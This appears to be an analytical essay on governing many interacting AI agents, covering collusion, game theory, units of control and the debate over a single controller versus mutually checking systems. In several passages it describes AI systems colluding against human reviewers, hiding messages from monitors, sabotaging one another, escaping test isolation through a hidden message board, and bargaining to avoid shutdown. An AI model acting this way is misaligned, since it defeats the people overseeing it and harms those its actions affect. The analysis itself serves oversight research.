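# Governing many interacting AI systems: cooperation, competition and units of control

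## AI agents in large numbers: basic terms and the questions in dispute

Governing many interacting AI systems means setting and enforcing rules for AI agents that work, trade and negotiate with one another. The subject overlaps with AI safety, economics and law. AI safety researchers have mostly studied one system at a time and tried to make it do what its makers and users want. Succeeding with each system does not guarantee that a group of them will behave well. Two agents can each serve their own customer faithfully and still get into a damaging conflict because the customers want different things. Agents that cause no trouble on their own can also learn to cooperate in ways that harm everyone else.

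### Agents, models, instances and principals

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or messages. (The border between an agent and a mere AI system is vague, and people in the field tend to keep the word for the more autonomous kind.)

A company that distributes bicycle parts might run a thousand copies of one AI model to do its buying and selling. The *model* is the trained network, in effect one very large file of numbers. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own instructions and its own memory of what it has done so far. One instance might negotiate with a brake manufacturer while another sets prices in the web shop. The distributor is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. It is also the *operator*, because it deploys the agents. The firm that trained the model is the *developer*. If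 the distributor instead rents its agents from a software firm, that firm is the operator, but the distributor is still the principal.

Most of the thousand deal with agents that somebody else built. The brake manufacturer runs its own agents, perhaps on a rival developer's model, and so do the shops that buy from the distributor. These agents all affect one another's results, and they form a *population*, whoever built or runs them.

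Some products already on sale use many instances of one model. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a document for programmers, describes a feature that lets a "root" agent start a tree of subagents, all with the same model and tools, and then combine their answers. ChatGPT's highest setting uses the same arrangement, according to OpenAI's *Builders guide to GPT-5.6*.

### How far agents already work together

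Some groups are far larger. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, settling one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. OpenAI reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. The agents working on the problem exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. OpenAI's staff helped organise the work. They gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from less promising work, and used a coding tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others.

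It is hard to tell from numbers like these how much the cooperation itself contributes and how much comes from using more computing. An experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, comes closer to separating the two. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and it could search places where Anthropic had not sent the separate agents. In the core code, where the separate agents did look, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

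Until recently, people designed the teamwork between agents by hand. When the research institute Epoch AI published *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anthropic's research assistant still used a prompt that fixed each subagent's role and how many to start. Epoch AI expected training to replace such prompts, and that has begun. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) points out that developers now train agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks and gathers the results. Public information shows only this kind of training so far, but Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects more complex kinds to follow because developers want agents for increasingly large tasks.

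A method without any orchestrator comes from Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*. They took four copies of a small language model and gave each its own copy of a task, plus two tools, one to send messages and one to read them. Nobody had a role or a turn. The whole team received a single reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent reached the right answer and 0 otherwise. A success therefore earns at least 0.75, and a team that wastes fewer words earns more. For each problem, the researchers ran eight teams, compared each team's reward with the average of the eight, and adjusted the model towards what the better teams had written, including their messages.

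In one task, each agent held a private number, and the team had to collect and sort all the numbers. Teams of eight, twice the size used in training, solved over 25 times as many of these problems as the strongest alternative. In another task, a maze search, agents that communicated cut repeated work by nearly half and beat the same number of solitary agents by up to 9.4 percentage points. When the researchers rewarded each agent only for its own success, cooperation suffered. This may have been because sending a message uses the sender's tokens but helps another agent. The models were small and the tasks artificial, but the agents were identical copies in both versions, and only the reward changed.

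### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the source of the usual names for the ways a group of agents can fail. It sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals overlap.

**Miscoordination** is failure to cooperate by agents that share a goal. Agents share a goal in this sense only if they succeed or fail together, as members of a relay team do and rivals for a gold medal do not. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Both copies had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and either convention would have worked if both had followed it, but they failed to clear a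 path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

This gets harder as the number of agents grows, at least where one agent must hear from all the others. Jha and colleagues show that if each message gets through and is correctly noted with probability q, a given agent in a group of N has complete information with probability q to the power N − 1. If q is 0.9, that probability is 73% in a group of four and 21% in a group of sixteen.

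**Conflict** is failure to cooperate by agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues count as conflict any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. By this definition, agents who overfish a lake are in conflict even if none of them is hostile. Their example is GovSim, a test that Piatti and colleagues built in 2024, in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. Agents can also be hostile, as when Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages and they sabotaged one another's work.

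**Collusion** is cooperation that harms others, whether by agreement or by tacit adjustment. From 2017, many German petrol stations let adaptive algorithms set their prices. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% in all markets with more than one. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up. Those algorithms were simple compared with current agents, but language models also collude. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, they matched prices to the penny even without a private channel.

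Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion arise instead from a gap between the agents' goals and what people want from the group, and more capable agents may make both worse.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Game theory has a standard model of why agents with partly opposed goals fail to cooperate. Suppose the distributor's agent and the brake manufacturer's agent make a deal, and each can honour it (cooperate) or cheat (defect). They choose at the same time. In each cell below, the payoff of the distributor's agent comes first.

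| | Manufacturer's agent cooperates | Manufacturer's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Distributor's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Distributor's agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the other side cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other side does. Both sides can work this out, so both defect and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by cooperating.

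Repeating the game a fixed number of times does not help, in theory. In the last round nobody has a future to protect, so both defect. Both know this in the round before, which therefore has no bearing on the future either, and so on back to the start. (The argument needs each side to be certain of the other's perfect rationality. Real people cooperate in long games until the last few rounds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes.)

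An open-ended game is different. Let the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a point in the next round is worth now. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that there will be a next round at all. Now let both agents follow a harsh rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

and an agent that cheats now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

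5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from cheating a cooperator and the payoff from mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, an honest agent gets 30 and a cheat gets 14. At δ = 0.3, the cheat gets more, about 5.4 against 4.3. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two agents that expect each other to defect will both defect, however patient they are, because neither gains by being the only one to change.

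The same table can describe two rival distributors, where "cooperate" means keeping prices high and "defect" means undercutting the other. The payoffs are unchanged, but the cooperation they sustain is now a cartel, and the table leaves out the shops that pay the high prices.

The cartel is more stable when its members can change prices more often. If each distributor changes its prices once a week and values next week's profit at half of this week's, δ is 0.5 and the cartel only just holds. If agents reset the prices every day, δ from one day to the next is the seventh root of 0.5, or about 0.91. A distributor that cheats then gains only a day of extra sales before the punishment starts, instead of a week.

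Making AI agents "more cooperative" is not obviously a good policy. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, who founded cooperative AI as a field, warned at the outset in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that agents can use their skill at cooperating to exclude others, and that some of the abilities cooperation requires are close to those needed for coercion. Judging such a policy therefore requires asking who is cooperating with whom, and who is harmed as a result.

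### Where AI agents differ from the players in the textbook

The players in the table are two fixed individuals who stay in existence and choose separately. AI agents need not be any of that.

Running another copy of a trained model costs far less than training one, so a principal can add a hundred agents to a market within hours. This causes problems for any scheme that counts agents, such as one that gives each agent a vote or a ration.

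*Deletion.* The threat of permanent retaliation deters only a player that will make more deals. If the distributor deletes each instance after one deal, retaliation can hurt the distributor but not the instance. The condition δ ≥ 0.5 must then hold for the distributor, and the other side needs a way to tell whose agent it is dealing with.

*Merging and replacement.* During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI pooled the findings of separate groups and moved its agents to a newer version of the model while they were still working. It is unclear what it would mean to hold a grudge against an agent with that history, or to keep a promise to it.

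*Speed.* Those 2.7 million messages in 88 hours come to eight or nine a second. No human supervisor reads at that rate.

Copies of one model have *identical dispositions*, meaning that they tend to do the same thing even when they have a vast range of options. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a programming project, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If one copy makes a mistake, many others are therefore likely to make it too. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different backgrounds and run on different models, but still much less than among people.

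This last difference complicates the prisoner's dilemma. If two players are so alike that their choices always match, they can only both cooperate, for 3 each, or both defect, for 1 each. Some decision theorists conclude that near-copies should therefore cooperate even in a single round. Others answer that one copy's choice does not cause the other's, so the original argument for defecting still holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Danielson designed programs that can read an opponent's code, including one that cooperates with copies of itself and defects against a program that always defects. But similarity can also lead language models to defect together. In Anthropic's repeated version of the game, with communication allowed, the copies all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, and their scores collapsed.

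### Units of control

Anyone who wants to govern such a population must choose a *unit of control*, the thing that a regulator or company names in a rule, watches, and can sanction or stop. There are at least seven candidates.

| Unit | In the distributor's case | What can slip past |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | The one copy that buys brakes | The other 999 have the same habits |
| Model | The trained network behind all thousand | Agents on other models, and the effect of each operator's own instructions |
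| Operator | The distributor, which deploys the agents | Whatever arises between its agents and other firms' agents |
| Developer | The firm that trained the model | What customers do with the model afterwards |
| Legal entity | Any person or company that a court can hold liable, perhaps the distributor, perhaps the developer | Harm to which many parties each contribute a little |
| Group | The agents that in fact act together, such as those of rival distributors that keep prices in step | Membership changes quickly, and the group may have no owner |
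| Shared environment | The marketplace, payment system or code store where agents meet | Dealings that move somewhere else |

The choice matters partly because safe members do not always make a safe group. As Anderson argues, a group can lack a good property that all its members have, and it can have a dangerous ability that none of them has. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents in test runs that should have been separate found one another through a hidden message board and attacked another company together.

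### Five views and four questions

Five views on how to govern AI agents in large numbers run through the debate.

- **One controlling system.** A single AI system, or a single authority with AI at its disposal, should be strong enough to stop any other system from doing serious harm.
- **Rival systems that check one another.** Safety comes from having many separate systems, none of them dominant, that can expose and resist one another's misconduct.
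- **Purpose-built markets and institutions.** People should design the marketplaces, reputation systems and courts in which agents deal with one another, so that agents pursuing their own ends produce acceptable results.
- **Legal responsibility for every agent.** Behind each agent there should be a person or company that answers in law for what it does.
- **Competition as the hazard.** Rivalry among AI systems, and among the firms that build them, favours those that give human interests the least weight, so the rivalry itself needs restraint.

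A person may hold two of these views at once. The views differ on four questions, and evidence can help answer each of them.

*Do agents left together cooperate or compete?* Relying on rival systems as a safeguard works poorly if they collude and causes damage if they fight. If either happens often, that strengthens the case for a single controller or for carefully built institutions.

*Which unit should the rules apply to?* Those who stress legal responsibility start with the person or company behind the agent, while those who want new institutions start with the environment the agents share. If dangerous behaviour arises from the group rather than from any one agent, rules for single agents will not address it.

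One question in dispute is whether outside rules can bind AI agents. For rules to bind, penalties such as a fine, a ban or a bad reputation must change what agents do, and keep working on agents that are fast, easily replaced and perhaps able to evade them. Institutions and liability depend on such penalties working, and so does a controlling system, which must enforce its own rules on everyone else.

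*Does care for human interests survive selection?* Agents that win customers or resources get copied and the rest get switched off, so traits that help an agent spread become more common, whether or not anyone wanted them. If consideration for people puts an agent at even a slight disadvantage, that consideration may slowly disappear, and those who see competition as the hazard expect that it will. Those who don't need some reason to think that consideration for people helps an agent compete at least as much as it hinders, or that somebody can make this true.

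## The case for one controlling system

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that, until recently, most discussion of advanced AI assumed one system would end up in control of everything. The case for wanting that outcome, not just expecting it, starts from the idea of a *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with only one decision-making agency at the top. Such an agency can stop any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

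Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined a singleton broadly. The term covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful AI, and even a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another over outsiders. A singleton can contain a huge number of agents with different aims, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve coordination problems that span the whole world. Bostrom thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and he argued only for a good one.

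### Why many controllers might do worse

In his 2014 book on machine superintelligence, Bostrom described the alternative, a *multipolar* world in which several superintelligent powers compete. He thought such a world might be neither attractive nor lasting. Because software is easy to copy, the number of AI workers could keep doubling within minutes until they filled the available hardware, and human wages would fall below what a person needs to live on, though people who owned capital could still become very rich. A singleton's values would almost entirely determine the outcome, whereas in a multipolar world the outcome would also depend on how the powers interact, which none of them chooses.

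The argument for a single controller has three steps.

*Rivals harm one another.* Suppose each of ten developers can release a new model a month early by skipping some tests. An early release earns its developer 10 but creates a risk that sets each of the ten developers back by 2. A developer that rushes is better off by 10 − 2 = 8, whatever the others do. So all ten rush, and each ends up with 10 − 20 = −10.

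*Agreements need an enforcer.* The ten could agree to wait, but each would still gain 8 by breaking the agreement. Retaliation can keep such a deal alive when the players meet again and again, but it comes too late if the first breach is a catastrophe, and it cannot start if nobody notices the breach. Hendrycks (2025), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook, shows what an enforcer changes with a game that he takes from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Two neighbours each choose between peace and aggression:

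| What happens to a player | Payoff without an enforcer | Payoff with an enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay peaceful | 5 | 5 |
| It attacks a peaceful neighbour | 10 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| It stays peaceful and its neighbour attacks | −100 | −100 |
| Both attack | −50 | −50 − 200 = −250 |

Without an enforcer, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides attack. An enforcer can make staying peaceful the better choice whatever the neighbour does, even if it doesn't catch every attacker. If it punishes an attack with probability p, attacking a peaceful neighbour brings 10 − 15p on average, which is less than the 5 from staying peaceful once p is above one third. If the neighbour attacks too, a p above one quarter is enough.

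*One decision-maker can take all the harm into account.* A single owner of all ten developers would weigh the 20 of damage against the 10 of gain and wait, without needing an agreement. A single government could instead fine any developer that rushed. But a decision-maker considers only the harm it cares about. If the risk falls on the public and not on the developers, one merged company has no more reason to wait than ten separate ones. The argument therefore supports a single controller that answers to the people who would be harmed, although such a controller is much harder to build than one that doesn't.

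Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a reason to want much stricter enforcement than the game requires. He considers the possibility that, at some level of technology, civilisation would almost certainly be devastated by default, for instance because anyone with basic training in biology could kill millions. The enforcer would then have to stop nearly all offenders before they acted, so catching one in three would not be enough.

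The claim that agreements need an enforcer is open to dispute. *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* points out that countries already converge on many policies without a world government, because the elites who set policy share a culture and talk to one another. It also raises an old worry that world governments would be especially prone to decay and hard to hold to account. This convergence is real, but I expect it to be weakest where a country gains by being the exception, as in the example of the ten developers.

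### Three kinds of single controller

People who argue about "centralising" AI often have different things in mind.

**One world authority** would set limits that bind every country. One proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Much of the plan concerns verification, because the parties do not trust each other. People could keep using today's AI systems, so the bicycle distributor's thousand agents could still bargain freely. The coalition would also fall short of a singleton if its members could leave.

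**One AI project** would be the only organisation allowed to build the most capable models. It would control what those models are like and who gets access to them. How much it left uncontrolled would depend on its design. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), assesses an international version in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Forethought researchers have also discussed an arrangement based on Intelsat, the body that countries set up in the 1960s to jointly run communications satellites. This arrangement would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure and sell access to it, rather than treating it as a weapon or a science project.

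Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone deciding that it should.

**One overseer AI** would enforce rules on all other AI systems. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that guaranteed security and a few other background conditions but was hardly noticeable in daily life. It might stop an agent from breaking into a power grid while leaving prices, contracts and most other dealings alone. Of the three, only the overseer would act directly on agents while they work.

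Such an overseer is usually called an "AI Leviathan", after the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy. Hendrycks uses the term for an institution of AIs that could counteract or "domesticate" selfish ones, and he warns that people could lose control of it unless its relationship with them is transparent and benefits both sides. His earlier paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes the Leviathan as a group of cooperating AIs rather than one machine. The group would unite against any member that tried to dominate, much as bands of early humans held down would-be tyrants.

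A lone overseer has to be stronger than all the systems it might need to stop, or they could combine against it, whereas Hendrycks's coalition works only as long as no agent is stronger than all the rest together. He also admits that a coalition could be catastrophic if its members colluded against people. His version has at least as much in common with rival systems that check one another as with a singleton, so it would be a mistake to cite him as simply in favour of one supreme AI.

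### Errors with no outside check

Bostrom himself raised the most obvious objection to a singleton, which is that a bad one faces none of the pressures that can correct a badly run state. Such a state's competitors may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to countries that do better. Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies going inside it. I find this reply weak, because a singleton that has gone wrong may well end that variety.

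A better reply is that more systems mean more chances for one to go wrong. Suppose each independently built system has a 2% chance of being dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. With ten systems, the chance that at least one is that dangerous is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

The other nine might stop it, however. If they succeed with probability c, the risk becomes

1 − (1 − 0.02 × (1 − c))¹⁰

and this falls back to about 2% when c is 0.9. More generally, when the risk from each system is small, n systems are safer than one only if containment works with a probability above roughly 1 − 1/n. The 2% is invented, but the break-even point hardly depends on it.

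Much therefore depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Hendrycks thinks that similarly powerful AIs may be the best chance of stopping a malicious one, and he compares a varied population of AIs to a farm with several crops, which a single disease cannot wipe out. But he notes that releasing a deadly pathogen may be much easier than producing a vaccine in time. The sum also holds only if the ten systems fail independently. If they are all copies of one model, they may turn dangerous together, with nothing left to contain them.

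The 2% might also differ between the two cases. A developer without rivals can spend longer on testing, but it has no competitors looking for faults in its systems.

### Who holds the centre

A single controller could also work as designed but serve the wrong people. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. An institution's leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could build secret, hard-to-detect loyalties into AI systems. Or a few people could have sole access to the abilities a coup requires, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

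*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now need other people to keep them in power. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders or delay carrying them out, but an AI workforce may remove that check. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in Bostrom's book, said a state could copy one loyal digital mind billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its views could drift. He observed that the same method could enforce a liberal constitution or create a permanent tyranny.

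Hadshar and Davidson apply the worry to AI companies in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the Western projects would remove the outsiders with enough expertise to expose wrongdoing. The merged project could keep its best systems for itself, because it would no longer have to sell them to keep up with competitors. It would probably also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

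Defenders of a single project answer that its role could be limited. Hadshar and Davidson themselves sketch a design in which the project would only train the basic models and test them for safety, while private companies would adapt the models and compete to sell access. But they had seen no plan that would clearly keep such limits in place once the project had become very powerful. Competing firms have to sell their products to survive, whereas a monopoly would do so because a policy required it, and that policy could change.

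What a merger would buy in return is less certain than it seems:

- Western companies would no longer race one another, though regulation might achieve some of that anyway.
- Pooling computing power could extend the American lead over China and allow a pause at the critical moment. But China might centralise too, and a project justified by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.
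- Thieves would have fewer places to attack, and a far more valuable prize in the one that remained.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging AI projects would probably do more harm than good. They say what might change their minds, including proof that only a single project could be made secure. Their conclusion depends heavily on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want) below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept all their reasoning about power and still prefer one project, provided that it made misalignment less likely.

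### The population inside the controller

A single controller would still be many agents, because it would run thousands or millions of instances that had to divide up the work. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives an example of how dividing work can go wrong. In 2010, one US government agency ran a campaign to make Americans eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat, including cheese, though both were carrying out the same government's goals. An AI that delegates parts of its task to other AIs could have the same problem, since the parts may not add up to the original goal, and the AIs below it may try to preserve themselves or gain influence.

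Bostrom's reply is the *superorganism*, a group whose members are all fully committed to one goal, like the cells of a body. Its members would need little supervision and would even accept deletion when they were no longer useful. People cannot build an organisation like that, but a developer that can choose the motives of its AI systems might be able to. This assumes that the developer can reliably give many agents the same goal, and the difficulty of doing so is part of what makes AI hard to control.

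Even a shared goal might not be enough, as the ambulance simulations showed. OpenAI kept its Navier–Stokes agents on one problem, with help from its staff, but the company's agents have also acted together against its wishes. A central controller has advantages because it can read its agents' messages, change their instructions and switch them off without asking anybody, but it still needs some way of governing a population of agents.

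### Would one controller come about anyway?

Some people support a single controller because they believe there will be one in any case, and that people can only choose which. Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not in the long run, because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. His book adds that if AI research speeds up enormously, a lead of a few days could be decisive, because the leader might complete the next breakthrough within hours. He recognised that such a lead would not be decisive if rivals could copy or steal the technology equally fast.

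Hadshar and Davidson doubt that centralisation is inevitable. The rising cost of training favours fewer projects, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it, the market could support at least two. Governments could also make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, which would limit its lead.

Predictions of this kind have failed before. *Pause at least after unipolarity* cites Bertrand Russell's 1950 forecast that the century would end in world government, global war or population collapse. It also cites the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who suspects that a single controller seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. One wrong forecast proves little, but Ngo's suspicion seems fair to me, since a ruler is much easier to picture than an equilibrium.

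### Evidence that would favour one controller

The case would be stronger if agents of similar power regularly failed to stop a dangerous one, or stopped it only after it had done great damage. On the assumptions above, ten independent systems that stopped a dangerous one 80% of the time would still be about twice as risky as a single system. The case would also be stronger if rival developers kept breaking safety agreements that had no enforcer, or if penalties from separate companies and marketplaces had little effect on agents that could move elsewhere.

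None of that would show that a central controller could do better. Its supporters would need examples of one operator keeping very large groups of agents to their assigned goal over long periods, including when the agents could gain by departing from it. They would also need tests that reliably find secret loyalties, and limits on the people at the centre that had held when those people tried to remove them. Supporters of a treaty on AI training have less to show, mainly that inspectors can detect a large hidden training run and that the members will act when they do.

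## The case for many rival systems that check one another

Even a single controller would need AI systems to watch other AI systems, because no human staff could keep up. People who favour many rival systems want to rely on such checking everywhere, without a controller. They assume that systems with different jobs and incentives will tend to expose one another's faults, even if no one system can be presumed trustworthy.

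### Intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI need not take the form of one powerful agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from the services AI systems provide to their users. A translation system, for example, may need to know a lot of chemistry, history and psychology to translate very well, but training it to translate efficiently gives it no other use for that knowledge.

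The full range of such systems, which he calls *comprehensive AI services*, could be as capable as any single agent, because one of the services is developing new services. Suppose a hospital needs a system to read a new kind of scan. Development services would define the task, then train, test and deliver a system that would not need the ability to redesign itself. Developers could test each part separately, limit the information it receives, and use other systems to look for its mistakes.

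Drexler admits that plenty of danger would remain. Anyone with access to such services could use them to build a self-directed agent, and he expects someone will unless others actively prevent it. Linked services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it.

AI development has partly departed from the services model. An online comment, *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, objects that ChatGPT's identical copies look more like one big agent than a society of different ones. Companies now give many agents separate tasks, but those agents are often copies of one model, as in OpenAI's tree of subagents. Drexler treats his argument about collusion as separate from the services model, and that argument sets no limit on how intelligent the systems are.

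His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) applies that argument to large projects. Competing AI systems would propose plans and criticise them. Advised by other competing systems, people would choose a plan. Specialised agents would then carry out the steps, and other systems would monitor budgets, milestones and legal compliance. Large human organisations already divide work in much this way.

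### Civilisation as a precedent

*Welcome New Players*, a Foresight Institute book chapter by Miller, Duettmann and Peterson, describes civilisation as an existing superintelligence, since it combines the abilities of people and institutions to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. It has no overall goal. People make requests of one another and, when things go well, deal only if each side expects to gain. AI systems could join on the same terms without anyone first having to settle which values are right.

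Their model for mutual checks is the US Constitution, which gives each official limited power and sets institutions against one another. Its designers created this friction deliberately because they cared more about avoiding tyranny than finding the best possible government.

Miller, Duettmann and Peterson also see a security risk in aiming for a single controller. If rival countries, some of them nuclear-armed, believe that one country is about to build an AI that could take over the world, they have a reason to attack first, even if such an AI is impossible.

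Like Hendrycks's coalition of AIs, the arrangement fails if one member becomes too strong for the rest, because that member may then do better by force than by trade. The chapter also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain by specialising and trading even if one is better at everything. This principle doesn't show that the weaker side will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger side will prefer trading to taking. The chapter itself attributes the mistreatment of animals to the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species.

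Voluntary dealings can also turn out badly when nobody has bad aims. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two agents that provide a service together and care mainly about its quality. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower choice. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if its choice was the lower one or 2 if the choices were equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, its partner then does best by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues until both choose 0 and each gets 2.

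### What should make collusion difficult

Suppose a government asks an AI system for a plan to protect its electricity grid and has twenty other systems look for flaws. The plan contains a hidden weakness that would let AI systems take over the grid later. The deception works only if all twenty critics keep quiet about it.

In 2019, Drexler listed five conditions that should make this kind of collusion hard, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds limited communication as a sixth.

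- A large number of systems take part. Each additional critic is one more that might report the flaw.
- A single defector is enough to ruin the scheme. If one credible report blocks the plan, the colluders need all twenty critics to stay silent. If blocking it took a majority, ten silent critics would be enough to get it through.
- The systems differ in training, history and objectives. They are then less likely to share a hidden goal. Developers can also set their objectives against one another, for example by rewarding critics for the flaws they find, so that silence costs a critic something.
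- Communication is limited. Colluders have to agree on what to hide and what each will get in return. If the critics can't exchange messages with the proposer or with one another, they have to guess.
- Each system makes a single decision, which most of the others can't observe. An instance that reviews one plan and then shuts down has no next round, so the others can't keep it silent by threatening to retaliate.
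- The systems lack shared knowledge of their situation. A critic may not know how many others there are, whether they are willing to collude, or whether the government planted the flaw as a test. Even a critic that wants to collude can't count on the rest.

If each of the twenty critics has a 10% chance of reporting the flaw, independently of the others, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With forty critics it is about 1.5%.

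Limiting communication between AI systems is hard because they can hide messages in what they are allowed to say. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but was free to discuss the weather. When asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI correctly took this as a warning. In the grid example, the plan itself can carry a hidden message, since every critic has to read it.

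The conditions also suit some uses of AI better than others. Drexler had in mind systems that answer questions, and a panel of reviewers can easily be large, with members that are isolated and have no memory. The bicycle distributor's agents, however, deal with the same suppliers every week and need a record of past dealings. Even a reviewer may need memory to catch a deception that builds up through many small steps.

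### Why AIs might side with AIs

Critics of this approach think very capable systems would get around any such arrangement. If twenty systems much more intelligent than people can all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they will look for a way to cooperate. The designers may have made reporting seem like each system's best choice, but they can't rule out strategies they didn't think of.

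The systems could strike a bargain even if they wanted different things. Suppose two AIs have unrelated goals and people might shut both of them down. Each would rather take half of the world's resources, or even a coin toss for all of them, than lose everything. They would have nothing to bargain over only if their goals were exactly opposed. People might be left out of the bargain because they can't follow an AI's reasoning well enough to know whether it will keep a promise.

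Whether such a bargain holds depends on how far the systems can trust one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the twenty gets 5 if a takeover succeeds, 0 if another system exposes it first, and a safe 2 for exposing it. Staying silent is worth 5p on average, where p is the chance that the other nineteen all stay silent, so silence is the better choice only if p is above 0.4. If the nineteen decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be more than 95% likely to stay silent. Raising the reward for exposure to 4 raises that threshold to about 99%. Competition authorities use the same method when they offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess.

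An AI that gives even some weight to human interests might do better by siding with people than with nineteen systems that give those interests no weight, so a conflict would not necessarily put all the AIs on one side and people on the other.

Drexler considers a worst case in which isolated systems infer that others like them exist and all reason to the same conspiracy. He answers that systems this capable would also infer that some of the others are unlike them, including specialists and hostile judges, and would see that deception is risky. He also agrees with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the argument for robust collusion depended on many unstated assumptions. Drexler's answer is good as long as the systems remain unsure of one another, but software may be able to become sure in ways that people cannot.

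### Cooperation between programs that can read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines players of a prisoner's dilemma who each submit a computer program to choose for them. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that another program can read. Both players can therefore submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

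With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 for cheating a cooperator), it works as follows.

1. If both players submit this program, the texts match. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3.
2. If one player submits anything else, such as a program that always defects, the texts no longer match.
3. The other player's program then defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1.
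4. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

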